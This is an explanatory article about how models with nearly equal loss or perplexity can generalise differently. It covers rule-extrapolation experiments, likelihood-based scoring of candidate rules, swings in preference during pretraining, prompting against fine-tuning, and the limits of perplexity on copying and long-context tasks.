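To demonstrate the argument, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on all the a-and-b strings of up to 256 letters. They then gave the models every eight-letter prompt that cannot begin a correct string and checked whether the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's. They also trained two further versions with an extra loss term that rewarded particular completions of rule-breaking prompts.

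| Training | Validation loss | Completed strings with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples that end in unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that end in equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% |

The validation data don't include any of these completions, so the models' scores on them can't directly cause the small differences in loss. The two steered versions show that models can have nearly the same loss and opposite behaviour. Ordinary training may not produce such extremes, and the 20 ordinary runs varied less, from 34% to 63%.

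Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7% with a chance level of zero, the score of an untrained model. A model that always stops immediately is a harder baseline. Of the 256 possible eight-letter strings, 251 can't begin a correct string, and 69 of those already contain four of each letter, so always stopping would score 27.5%. The ordinary transformers beat this baseline, but by a smaller margin than they beat zero.

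### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the experiment to six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. Every test prompt broke one rule but could still satisfy the other. They call it rule extrapolation when the completed text obeys the remaining rule. They compared transformers with LSTMs, a newer LSTM design called xLSTM, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They also tried a linear model, but it couldn't fit the training languages. The scores below are percentages of completed prompts that obeyed the remaining rule, averaged over five seeds:

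| Remaining rule | Broken rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
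| Square brackets nest properly | Round brackets nest properly | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Square brackets come in pairs | Round brackets come in pairs | 12.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

Transformers did best on three of the languages and nearly matched the LSTMs on the last. They did worst on the two that require telling odd numbers from even ones, which other research has also found hard for transformers. They often broke the rule on those two languages even after ordinary prompts, so their low scores there don't show a failure specific to extrapolation.

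The two languages with equal counts of letters give the clearest comparison, because all four architectures in the table completed every ordinary prompt correctly. The transformers followed the counting rule most often after broken prompts in both languages, although their test loss was slightly higher than that of the others (0.022 against 0.019 with two letters, and 0.024 against 0.017 with three). Choosing the architecture with the lowest loss would therefore have ruled out the transformer, which extrapolated best.

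These scores are somewhat generous because Mészáros and colleagues selected the largest accuracy values. The linear model scored 27.5% on the a-and-b prompts by always ending the string immediately, so Mamba's 29.6% is hardly evidence that it extrapolated the counting rule.

Since the loss doesn't favour any completion of a broken prompt, the differences must come from the learner's inductive bias. Mészáros and colleagues propose a theoretical ideal based on Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to explanations of the data that shorter programs can produce. Ordinarily, enough data outweighs these initial weights, but for prompts that the source can't produce, they keep affecting the predictions even with infinite data. The ideal is uncomputable, but a preference for simple rules fits what the researchers saw during training, when a transformer first learned to put a's before b's and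 only later to match their numbers.

In a larger test using chess, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters to predict good moves. They removed positions with extra pieces from the training data, including every position with three white queens, which players can get only by promoting pawns. The model chose a legal move in all ordinary test positions, 97.2% of positions with extra pieces, and 90.2% of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. It matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish in 56.3% of ordinary test positions and 30.5% of those with extra pieces.

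### Does real text leave such gaps?

One could object that these examples depend on artificially narrow sources. Web text contains typing errors, quotations, puzzles and invented languages, so hardly any prompt has zero probability. If every prompt has nonzero probability, the formula above includes them all, and only a model that matches the source on every prompt can reach zero divergence.

This reply is correct about perfect models, but real models only come close to the minimum loss. Suppose a certain kind of sentence calls for a choice between two verbs once in every million tokens. The source uses the first verb 90% of the time and the second 10%, and a model reverses these probabilities. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, but averaged over all tokens it is less than two millionths of a nat. In the experiment with a's and b's, the standard deviation in loss between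 ordinary runs was 0.0011, about 600 times as large.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for learning from examples in a prompt. They start from a source whose most probable answer, as earlier work had shown, is the right one when the prompt contains enough examples. They then build a model by changing the source only on texts laid out as a long series of examples, making the second most probable answer slightly more probable than the first. The model answers such prompts wrongly, but this lowers the log-likelihood by at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whenever one occurs. The probability of such texts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so the divergence between the model and the source can be made arbitrarily small. The proof shows that such a model exists, though not that training would produce it.

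A small divergence between two models' output probabilities doesn't guarantee similar internal representations either. Under a mild condition, if two models have exactly the same output probabilities, the vectors in which they encode their inputs differ only by a linear transformation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this doesn't always hold when the probabilities are only close. They construct pairs of models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while no linear transformation relates their vectors.

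A training corpus also lacks many texts that its source could produce. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, point out that users almost never type a prompt that exactly matches a training text. Such a prompt is new in a weaker sense than "abaa", since more data from the same source could eventually include it, but a finished model has only the corpus it trained on.

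The best evidence for the reply is that models trained on the same text tend to behave alike on common benchmarks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. When models had the same pretraining data and similar loss on it, their losses on the correct answers to benchmark questions were also similar, even for designs as different as transformers and Mamba. After about 8 billion tokens of one web corpus, a Mamba model and a transformer of about the same size had average benchmark losses of 4.75 and 4.78. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and relies on it to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different training strategies and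 model sizes also fall on a single curve of benchmark results against validation loss.

This suggests that the inductive biases of standard designs are similar enough to fill many gaps in the training data in the same way. But averages can hide differences on single tasks. In another pair from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, both models had a validation loss of 2.90 on their training corpus, but their losses on a set of easy science questions were 5.27 and 5.73. The benchmarks also weren't designed to distinguish between candidate rules, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the models behave similarly beyond them. Further training can expose other differences. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining loss that differed in only one pretraining setting sometimes performed differently after fine-tuning.

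### Two ways to teach a model Basque

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found a large difference in behaviour at nearly equal perplexity when they taught existing models new languages. They took Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen very little Basque, and continued its pretraining for 10,000 steps, either on Basque text alone or on a mix in which 20% of the tokens were English.

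They measured perplexity on held-out Basque text and accuracy on Basque multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 26%. To test learning from examples separately from knowledge of Basque, they also wrote a benchmark called Copain. A typical prompt shows lists of numbers, each followed by its largest member, and ends with a list for the model to complete. The prompt includes no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

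| Model and further training | Basque perplexity | Basque questions (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, none | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| 13 billion parameters, none | 13.66 | 29.52 | 49.23 |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.52 | 47.80 |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.20 | 29.43 |

For the smaller model, the version without English scored less than half as high on Copain as the version with English, although its log-perplexity was only 0.07 nats higher. The larger model is a cleaner comparison because the version without English had slightly lower perplexity and still did much worse on both benchmarks. Across six comparisons, including newer models and two other languages, each version had the lower perplexity three times. The version with English scored higher on both benchmarks every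 time, though sometimes by less than a point.

The two versions trained on different text, but Elhady and colleagues also compared two ways of training the smaller model on the same Basque text. One was ordinary training and the other was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones. The LoRA model's perplexity was slightly worse, at 3.68 instead of 3.58, but it scored 39.61% on Copain instead of 20.12%. Lower loss therefore doesn't always mean greater ability, even when the training text is the same, at least when a model is adapting to a new language. LoRA didn't help with the Basque questions, where the model scored 28.03%.

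Elhady and colleagues measured the perplexity of the right and wrong answer labels on the Basque questions throughout training to find out when the damage occurred. When the training data included English, the perplexity of the wrong labels soon rose while that of the right labels stayed about the same. Without English, both rose sharply in the first few steps and stayed higher, with a much smaller gap between them. Copain scores fell to almost zero over the same steps and recovered only partly. Accuracy on the Basque questions didn't clearly differ between the versions until around step 3,000.

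The damage therefore showed up in the likelihood of the answer labels, well before it showed up in accuracy, but not in the likelihood of ordinary Basque text. Basque documents presumably contain few passages laid out like an exam with worked examples, so a model can lose its ability to handle them with little increase in perplexity.

### Scoring the completions directly

The non-identifiability argument applies only to likelihood on data from the training source, not to rule-specific test sets, where the disputed completions count towards the score. Suppose two models fit the source perfectly and so have the same loss on it. If one assigns probability 0.9 to completing "abaa" with "bb" and then stopping, and the other assigns it 0.01, their NLLs on that completion are 0.11 and 4.61 nats.

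The score should cover only the completion, not the prompt. A perfect model gives "abaa" a probability of zero, so the NLL of the whole string would be infinite whichever completion followed. A real network might give the first forbidden letter a probability of one in a million, which adds 13.8 nats to the NLL. This addition cancels in matched pairs with the same prompt, but not in unmatched test sets.

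Researchers also need to know the candidate rules before they can build the test sets. That was easy for strings of letters and chess, where the rules are explicit, and for exam questions with known answers. It is harder for a model trained on web text, because nobody has a list of the rules that fit its data, and a general collection of unusual prompts can't replace one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) warns that some benchmarks labelled out-of-distribution may be so close to the training data that high scores show only robustness to a small shift. Each result also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test set, so a model that completes "abaa" by the counting rule could still do something else after "bbbb".

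## Does the comparison work on large pretrained models?

Comparing likelihoods also works on large pretrained models, but the result is harder to interpret than for a small transformer trained from scratch. A model trained on much of the internet gives some candidate answers a higher probability than others before it sees any example of the task. Its training data may also have included examples that fit only one of the rules. Web text contains many sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here", so a web-trained model that gives the hierarchical test set a lower NLL may simply have learned the hierarchical rule from them. The difference in NLL still shows which rule the model's behaviour follows, but not which rule the learner would adopt if its training data fit both.

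Researchers get around this by creating a new ambiguity in a prompt or fine-tuning set. They then have to separate its effect from the effect of the model's existing knowledge.

### Answers with different starting probabilities

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Only one of the four options, "whirlpool bath", makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. A wrong but more common answer such as "puddle" can then score higher than the right one. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the right answer is written "U.S. of A."

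*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the difference between the top two options. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, the less likely one would still rank second even if the remaining 0.20 all belonged to its paraphrases. There is no such guarantee if the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.006.

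The usual correction subtracts the score that the answer gets without the question:

corrected score = ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | neutral prompt)

Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of an answer's probability with no prompt at all "vary wildly". They therefore used a short prompt typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:". For the largest version of GPT-3, the percentage of correct answers depended heavily on the scoring rule:

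| Dataset | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | Corrected for the answer's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Each scoring rule performs best on at least one dataset, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the results can influence the conclusion. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) fixed its main rule in advance for this reason. Its three scoring rules gave the highest score to the same option only about 60% of the time. It also found that a neutral prompt has to list the same options as the real one, because an option's own probability depends on which options are listed.

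Total log-probabilities also favour short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that it introduces one that depends on how the tokeniser splits words. The later pieces of a long word are often nearly certain given its beginning, so they raise the average. In that paper's grammar tests, "himself" takes two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns take one. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

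These corrections can also lower accuracy. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It found that both kinds of correction raised accuracy when the shorter option was correct and lowered it when the longer one was, with little or no gain on average. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared an English and a Spanish model trained on the same knowledge. The English model scored 5.3 points higher on ARC-Easy with raw likelihoods and 4.4 points higher after correction for the answers' own probabilities, but the two models performed almost equally when they generated their answers instead.

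Where the task allows it, a better remedy is to swap the answers, so that rule A calls for "yes" in half the items and "no" in the other half, while rule B calls for the opposite. If the model prefers rule A by r nats, and "yes" is b nats more probable than "no" whatever the question, the gap in log-probability between rule A's answer and rule B's is r + b in the first half and r − b in the second. The average is r, so there is no need to estimate b. Open-ended answers can't be swapped this way, and in a badly matched pair, a difference in how likely the two messages are can hide the model's preference between the rules. Hu and colleagues give the example of the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself", which a model could reasonably score above "Cordelia went to the store herself" because its message is likelier.

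Whether to correct the gap depends on what is being measured. The raw gap is the right measure of behaviour because it determines which answer the model will produce. The corrected gap estimates how much the examples or the question contributed to the model's preference.

### Subtracting the score from before training

The same idea applies to fine-tuning, with the original model as the baseline. In this invented example, a model trains on data that fit rules A and B equally well:

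| | Probability of A's answer | Probability of B's answer | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The fine-tuned model still prefers A by three to one, but fine-tuning moved it 1.20 nats towards B. Readers who see only the final gap might conclude that the model learned A from the fine-tuning data, while those who see only the change might think it now follows B.

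The change could also arise because fine-tuning flattened the model's probabilities in general, without teaching it anything about the rules. If fine-tuning halved every gap in log-probability, the gap here would fall from 2.30 to 1.15 nats, almost the same as in the table. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports this kind of flattening. When well-calibrated models were trained on Arabic questions, their probabilities became more spread out, but the correct answers didn't become more likely. One control is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on data in the same format but unrelated to either rule, and subtract its change as well.

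Another baseline is the same prompt without the examples, but it has a similar weakness. Examples show the format and topic as well as the rule, so adding them may make both candidate answers more probable, by different amounts, for reasons unrelated to the rule. A fairer baseline keeps the number and format of the examples but shuffles their answers.

### A simple and a complex source

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, placed the ambiguity in the prompt. Most of their experiments use small transformers trained from scratch, so they know exactly what the model has seen. The training sequences came from Markov chains, which choose each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. Those probabilities depend on only the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3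 chain that ignores the earlier two of those three symbols, so a sequence from an order-1 chain always fits an order-3 chain too.

For each training sequence, they chose the order at random and drew new transition probabilities, which the transformer had to work out from the sequence itself. They then gave it unseen sequences and compared its prediction for the next symbol with two calculations:

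- The bigram prediction counts what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.
- The tetragram prediction counts what followed the last three symbols.

The bigram and tetragram predictions can differ even on an order-1 sequence, because the tetragram counts are noisier. In 300 symbols from a three-letter alphabet, each letter appears about 100 times, but each run of three letters appears only about 11 times. Deora and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each prediction and the model's probabilities. The model was closer to the bigram prediction on order-1 sequences and to the tetragram prediction on order-3 sequences. It therefore followed the simpler source when that source was enough to explain the sequence.

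They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the log-probability of X under chains of order s is approximately

ln p(X | s) ≈ best fit − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) ln T

The last term penalises a source for its number of transition probabilities. With three letters and 300 symbols, the penalty is 17 nats for order 1 and 154 for order 3, so the order-3 source has to fit the sequence 137 nats better to make up the difference. It does so if the next symbol depends on the last three and the sequence is long enough, but not if the sequence came from an order-1 chain.

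A second experiment comes closer to strictly ambiguous data. The transformer saw lists of 20 numbers, each with a result calculated as a weighted sum. In the simple version of the task, only the first ten numbers affected the result. With 10 to 19 examples, a solution that uses only those ten numbers and another that uses all 20 can both fit every example exactly, but they generally give different results for a new list. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the ten-number solution.

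This preference depended on the training data. Transformers trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to bigram predictions for order-1 sequences, and the regression experiment gave a similar result. An ideal predictor trained on a mixture of both sources would also favour the simple one when it suffices. The experiments therefore show that transformers can learn this form of Occam's razor from a mixture, but they do not show that transformers apply it to every pair of rules. When a model trained on orders 1 and 3 received order-2 sequences, it avoided the bigram prediction but did not clearly follow the order-2 or order-3 prediction.

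Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training data they could not control. Each prompt contained strings of five to seven bits, each with a one-bit label. In the ambiguous prompts, every label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits, but these two rules gave different labels for the final string. Across 50 prompts at each setting, GPT-4's most probable answer generally followed the first bit. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often.

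This is weaker evidence for a preference for simplicity. Copying the first item may be more familiar from web text than taking a majority of three positions, and the test can't separate familiarity from simplicity. Since there are only two possible labels, any answer also matches one of the two rules, even if GPT-4 used a third. Having the simple rule copy the fourth bit instead would help separate familiarity from simplicity, and reporting the probabilities of both labels would show how strong the preference was.

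### A shallow pattern against the real task

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) measured such preferences throughout the pretraining of large models. In one test, the prompt contains 32 additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 62. Both rules fit all 32 examples, but a model that continues the sequence answers 33, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 6. The paper compares the probabilities the model gives to these two answers.

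They applied this test to saved checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data. The model preferred the correct answer on 81% of questions after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery together took less than 2% of the training so far. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model had switched to the pattern and not merely lost the ability to calculate reliably.

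Pretraining loss and accuracy on ten ordinary datasets looked stable throughout, so they did not reveal the swing in this model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. In-distribution test sets similarly failed to reveal differences in how small transformers generalised. Unequal starting probabilities are unlikely to explain the swing, since the answer strings and their general frequency in text were the same at every checkpoint.

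Accuracy alone could exaggerate the swing if the two answers were always nearly tied, because a small shift would then change which one won. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the pattern's answer, and this difference swung too. Unlike the log-likelihood gap, the difference shrinks when both probabilities are scaled down. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8, while 0.009 and 0.001 differ by only 0.008, although both pairs have a log-likelihood gap of 2.20 nats. A difference near zero can therefore mean that the model gives the two answers similar probabilities or that it puts most of its probability on some third answer.

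Their other tests set different kinds of shallow answer against the right one:

- In one, every example has the same answer, such as 83, and the final question has a different one.
- Another lists plainly true and plainly false claims, then asks about a claim that only sounds false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.
- A third reverses the labels of film reviews, so that "positive" means negative.

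The last of these tests measures whether a model follows the prompt or what it learned in pretraining. It is not ambiguous, because its examples contradict the ordinary meaning of the labels. Swings occurred on all these tests, and also in Apertus, another open model family. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 followed the shallow pattern more often, and on some tests followed it throughout.

Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which dominates. Two checks make ordinary training instability a less likely cause. A single further training step hardly changed the probabilities, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. In a small follow-up on the arithmetic test, they continued training on text chosen to favour either the pattern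 or the real task, and the model shifted steadily towards whichever the text favoured. However, the four random seeds in their main results changed only the examples in the prompts, so testing whether the swings recur at the same points would require repeating the pretraining.

The swings on different datasets were only weakly correlated. Across checkpoints, the scores on two sets of reversed film reviews had a correlation of 0.43, and the correlation between reviews and reversed topic labels was near zero, though it was strong between paraphrases of the same reviews. Correlations were higher in larger models, but their averages were still low, which is evidence against a single switch between shallow and general behaviour. A likelihood gap on one dataset is weak evidence about the gap on another, unless the datasets share both the task and the shallow pattern.

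Even so, the tests proved useful for choosing checkpoints. Wen and colleagues picked one at 4.5 trillion tokens that scored consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that scored badly, then trained both further in the same way. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer, and the later one resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. The comparison covered few checkpoints, so it doesn't establish how reliably the tests predict later generalisation.

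These results also complicate the idea that models follow the simplest rule. Continuing 1, 2, 3 looks simpler than doing arithmetic, yet OLMo3-32B often did the arithmetic. Short calculations may be easy for a model trained on them throughout pretraining, so simplicity has to be judged relative to the learner. Wen and colleagues tested several measures of the complexity of a network's internal solution, but none reliably predicted generalisation. At the best-matching layer, the measures' average correlations with generalisation were 0.35 to 0.56, but random values selected in the same way reached 0.4.

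### Learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning

Likelihood scoring can also compare two ways of teaching the same model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. They then measured the likelihood the model assigned to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt.

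The experiments used invented words to keep out earlier knowledge. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". These sentences differ by one word, so most of their starting probability cancels in the comparison. In a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, each wrong answer was true of another category, so the model couldn't choose by familiar word combinations. Before learning the facts, the model scored near chance on the simpler datasets, which is evidence that the answers weren't already in its training data or guessable from their wording.

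The model generally made more correct inferences from data in its prompt than from fine-tuning on that data. The difference was largest for descriptions of fictional celebrities. The fine-tuning data gave some celebrities' names only before their descriptions, and the test asked for the name that matched a description. The model almost always chose the right name when all the data was in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names.

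The score was low because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as completions in training, whatever description came before them. Fine-tuning can create unequal starting probabilities in this way, so the score near zero doesn't mean that the model had learned the wrong facts. Subtracting each name's score after an unrelated description would show whether the right description made any difference.

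The prompt's advantage varied with the material. It was smaller for the invented comparisons, and minimal when the only available fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, performance from the prompt fell considerably. Invented words remove the influence of prior knowledge, but they can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to the inference being tested.

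Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with artificial grammars and 18 open models. They argue that raw loss isn't comparable between fine-tuning and in-context learning, because fine-tuning changes the weights while in-context learning changes the prompt. The loss can also fall on ungrammatical strings that resemble the training strings, so a low loss doesn't show that a model has learned the grammar. They instead measured how well each model's losses separated grammatical strings from strings with one random edit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

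Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when given enough examples, while the model-family averages for prompting with up to 32 examples ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning was usually better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar, but the two methods did about equally well on grammars with some rules changed. These results are compatible with the advantage for prompts found with Gemini, since recognising strings from a slightly altered grammar is a different kind of generalisation from drawing a logical consequence of a fact. Ghosh and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the two methods' losses on the same strings, but it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This suggests that different strings are difficult for the two methods as the models learn the grammar better.

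### Observing what models write

Another approach is to train a large model on ambiguous data and look at its outputs. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned production models, mostly a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on prompts where two behaviours produce the same output. For example, each training prompt had a tag specifying an answer in English. The model could keep following the tag or start answering everything in English, and these behaviours would differ only on prompts with a Spanish tag. Before fine-tuning, the model followed both tags. After training on another model's English answers, it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

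Small changes reversed such results. The model still obeyed the tag when it was Spanish in training and English at test, and when the training tags varied between English, French and German. Training on requests to mention plants made the model mention plants when asked for animals, but training on requests for elephants did not carry over to requests for cats. The researchers found no general theory that predicted these outcomes.

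Training loss did not explain these changes in behaviour either. Some models changed their behaviour after training on their own earlier outputs, where a reduction in loss could not have driven the change. This is a practical case of non-identifiability, because the training prompts did not determine how the models would respond to other prompts.

Sampling outputs and scoring likelihoods detect different things. If a model would answer in English only 1% of the time, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one English answer. The probabilities of the first word could reveal the same tendency from a single prompt, and could show it growing during training before it appeared in any sample. But this works only if the opening words identify the behaviour. One of the Qwen experiments called for a solution with an arithmetic mistake somewhere in it, and no single token or fixed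 pair of answers can represent all such solutions. Sampling also reveals behaviours that nobody listed. If the model replied to the Spanish tag in German, a reader would notice, while a comparison between one English and one Spanish answer would still show a preference for one of them.

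## Why can likelihood and accuracy disagree on the same test set?

Likelihood and accuracy can disagree even when every test item has one clear right answer. Veličković and colleagues trace this to two properties of log-perplexity. It is an average over tokens, so one decisive mistake in a long text can have little effect on the score. It also depends on how confident a model is, so a more accurate model can get a worse score.

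### One wrong bit in a long string

The argument about averaging uses a copying task. A model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must then reproduce the string. Suppose a transformer copies a long string α correctly and confidently. Veličković and colleagues prove that it copies wrongly some string β that differs from α in one bit. Its log-perplexity on β also gets arbitrarily close to its log-perplexity on α as the strings get longer.

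*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing a few tokens in a long prompt has little effect on a transformer's predictions. For every tolerance η > 0 there is a fraction δ > 0 such that, if two prompts have the same length and the same last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most η. δ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt. Roughly, this holds because attention takes a weighted average over the preceding tokens, and one token among thousands has little weight. Tokens near the start are harder to handle because the positions just after them average over only a few others, and much of the proof shows that their influence is limited too.

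The copying result follows in five steps:

1. Assume that the model gives every correct bit of α a probability above ½ + ε, however much of α it has to copy.
2. Choose a tolerance η no larger than ε, and take the first N bits of α, with N greater than 1/δ. Flip the bit at any position j to get β.
3. Ask the model to copy β. As long as it has written the same bits as α, its prompt differs from the one for α in a single token. The next bit of α therefore keeps a probability above one half.
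4. Under greedy decoding, the model writes out α again, which is wrong at position j.
5. Average the loss over the N bits of β. All but one of the terms are nearly the same as for α, and the term for the wrong bit is at most M, the largest loss that the software's numerical limits allow.

In symbols,

|log-perplexity on β − log-perplexity on α| ≤ M/N + 2η

The 2 is there because the logarithm of a probability above one half changes at most twice as fast as the probability. A small enough η and a large enough N make the right-hand side as small as one likes. (The bound printed in the paper has a sign error, but the conclusion holds.)

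As an invented example, suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and the model gives each bit of α a probability of 0.999, whichever of the two strings it is copying. The log-perplexity is 0.0010 nats on α and 0.0079 on β, or perplexities of 1.001 and 1.008. Exact match is 100% on α and 0% on β. The mistake is clear in the total NLL, which is 1.0 nats on α and 7.9 on β. It is as hard to see in per-bit accuracy as in perplexity, since the model gets 99.9% of the bits of β right. The disagreement therefore arises because perplexity averages over tokens while exact match is all-or-nothing, and the logarithm contributes little.

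The theorem applies to transformers whose positional encodings, the vectors that represent each token's position, stay within fixed bounds at any text length. This includes the rotary encodings common in current models. The theorem doesn't cover models that scale up attention with the logarithm of the length, and it may not cover models that write out more reasoning for longer inputs. The proof also assumes greedy decoding. With random sampling, the model in the example would copy even α correctly only 37% of the time. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the effect becomes noticeable.

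Veličković and colleagues therefore looked for it in a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and in Gemma 3 4B, a general Google model with 4 billion parameters. The string α was all zeros, and β was the same except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, while the two log-perplexities moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early. Both tests used only this pair of strings. Other pairs might behave differently, because copying the final 1 requires the model to track how many zeros it has written.

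Pasten and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in a more practical task. They asked models whether short Python functions were free of syntax errors, using 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one token. Llama 3 8B gave different answers for the correct and broken versions in 21% of pairs, and Microsoft's Phi-4 never did.

### Scoring only the tokens that need the context

Averaging causes the same problem in ordinary long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of context, had perplexity comparable to models built for much longer texts. Most words depend mainly on the few sentences before them, so a model can predict them well without using the rest of the document.

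Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text. A strong second model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats and its probability with the full text exceeds e⁻², or about 0.14. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. The proposed metric, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens.

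One study calculated both kinds of perplexity on 50 government reports and compared them with models' scores on three benchmarks of long-text understanding. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity over all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

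Key tokens are rare, so they have little effect on average loss. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) later evaluated models on government reports, where key tokens made up 1.42% of the text. A model that did one nat worse on each key token and equally well on the rest would have an average loss only 0.014 nats higher.

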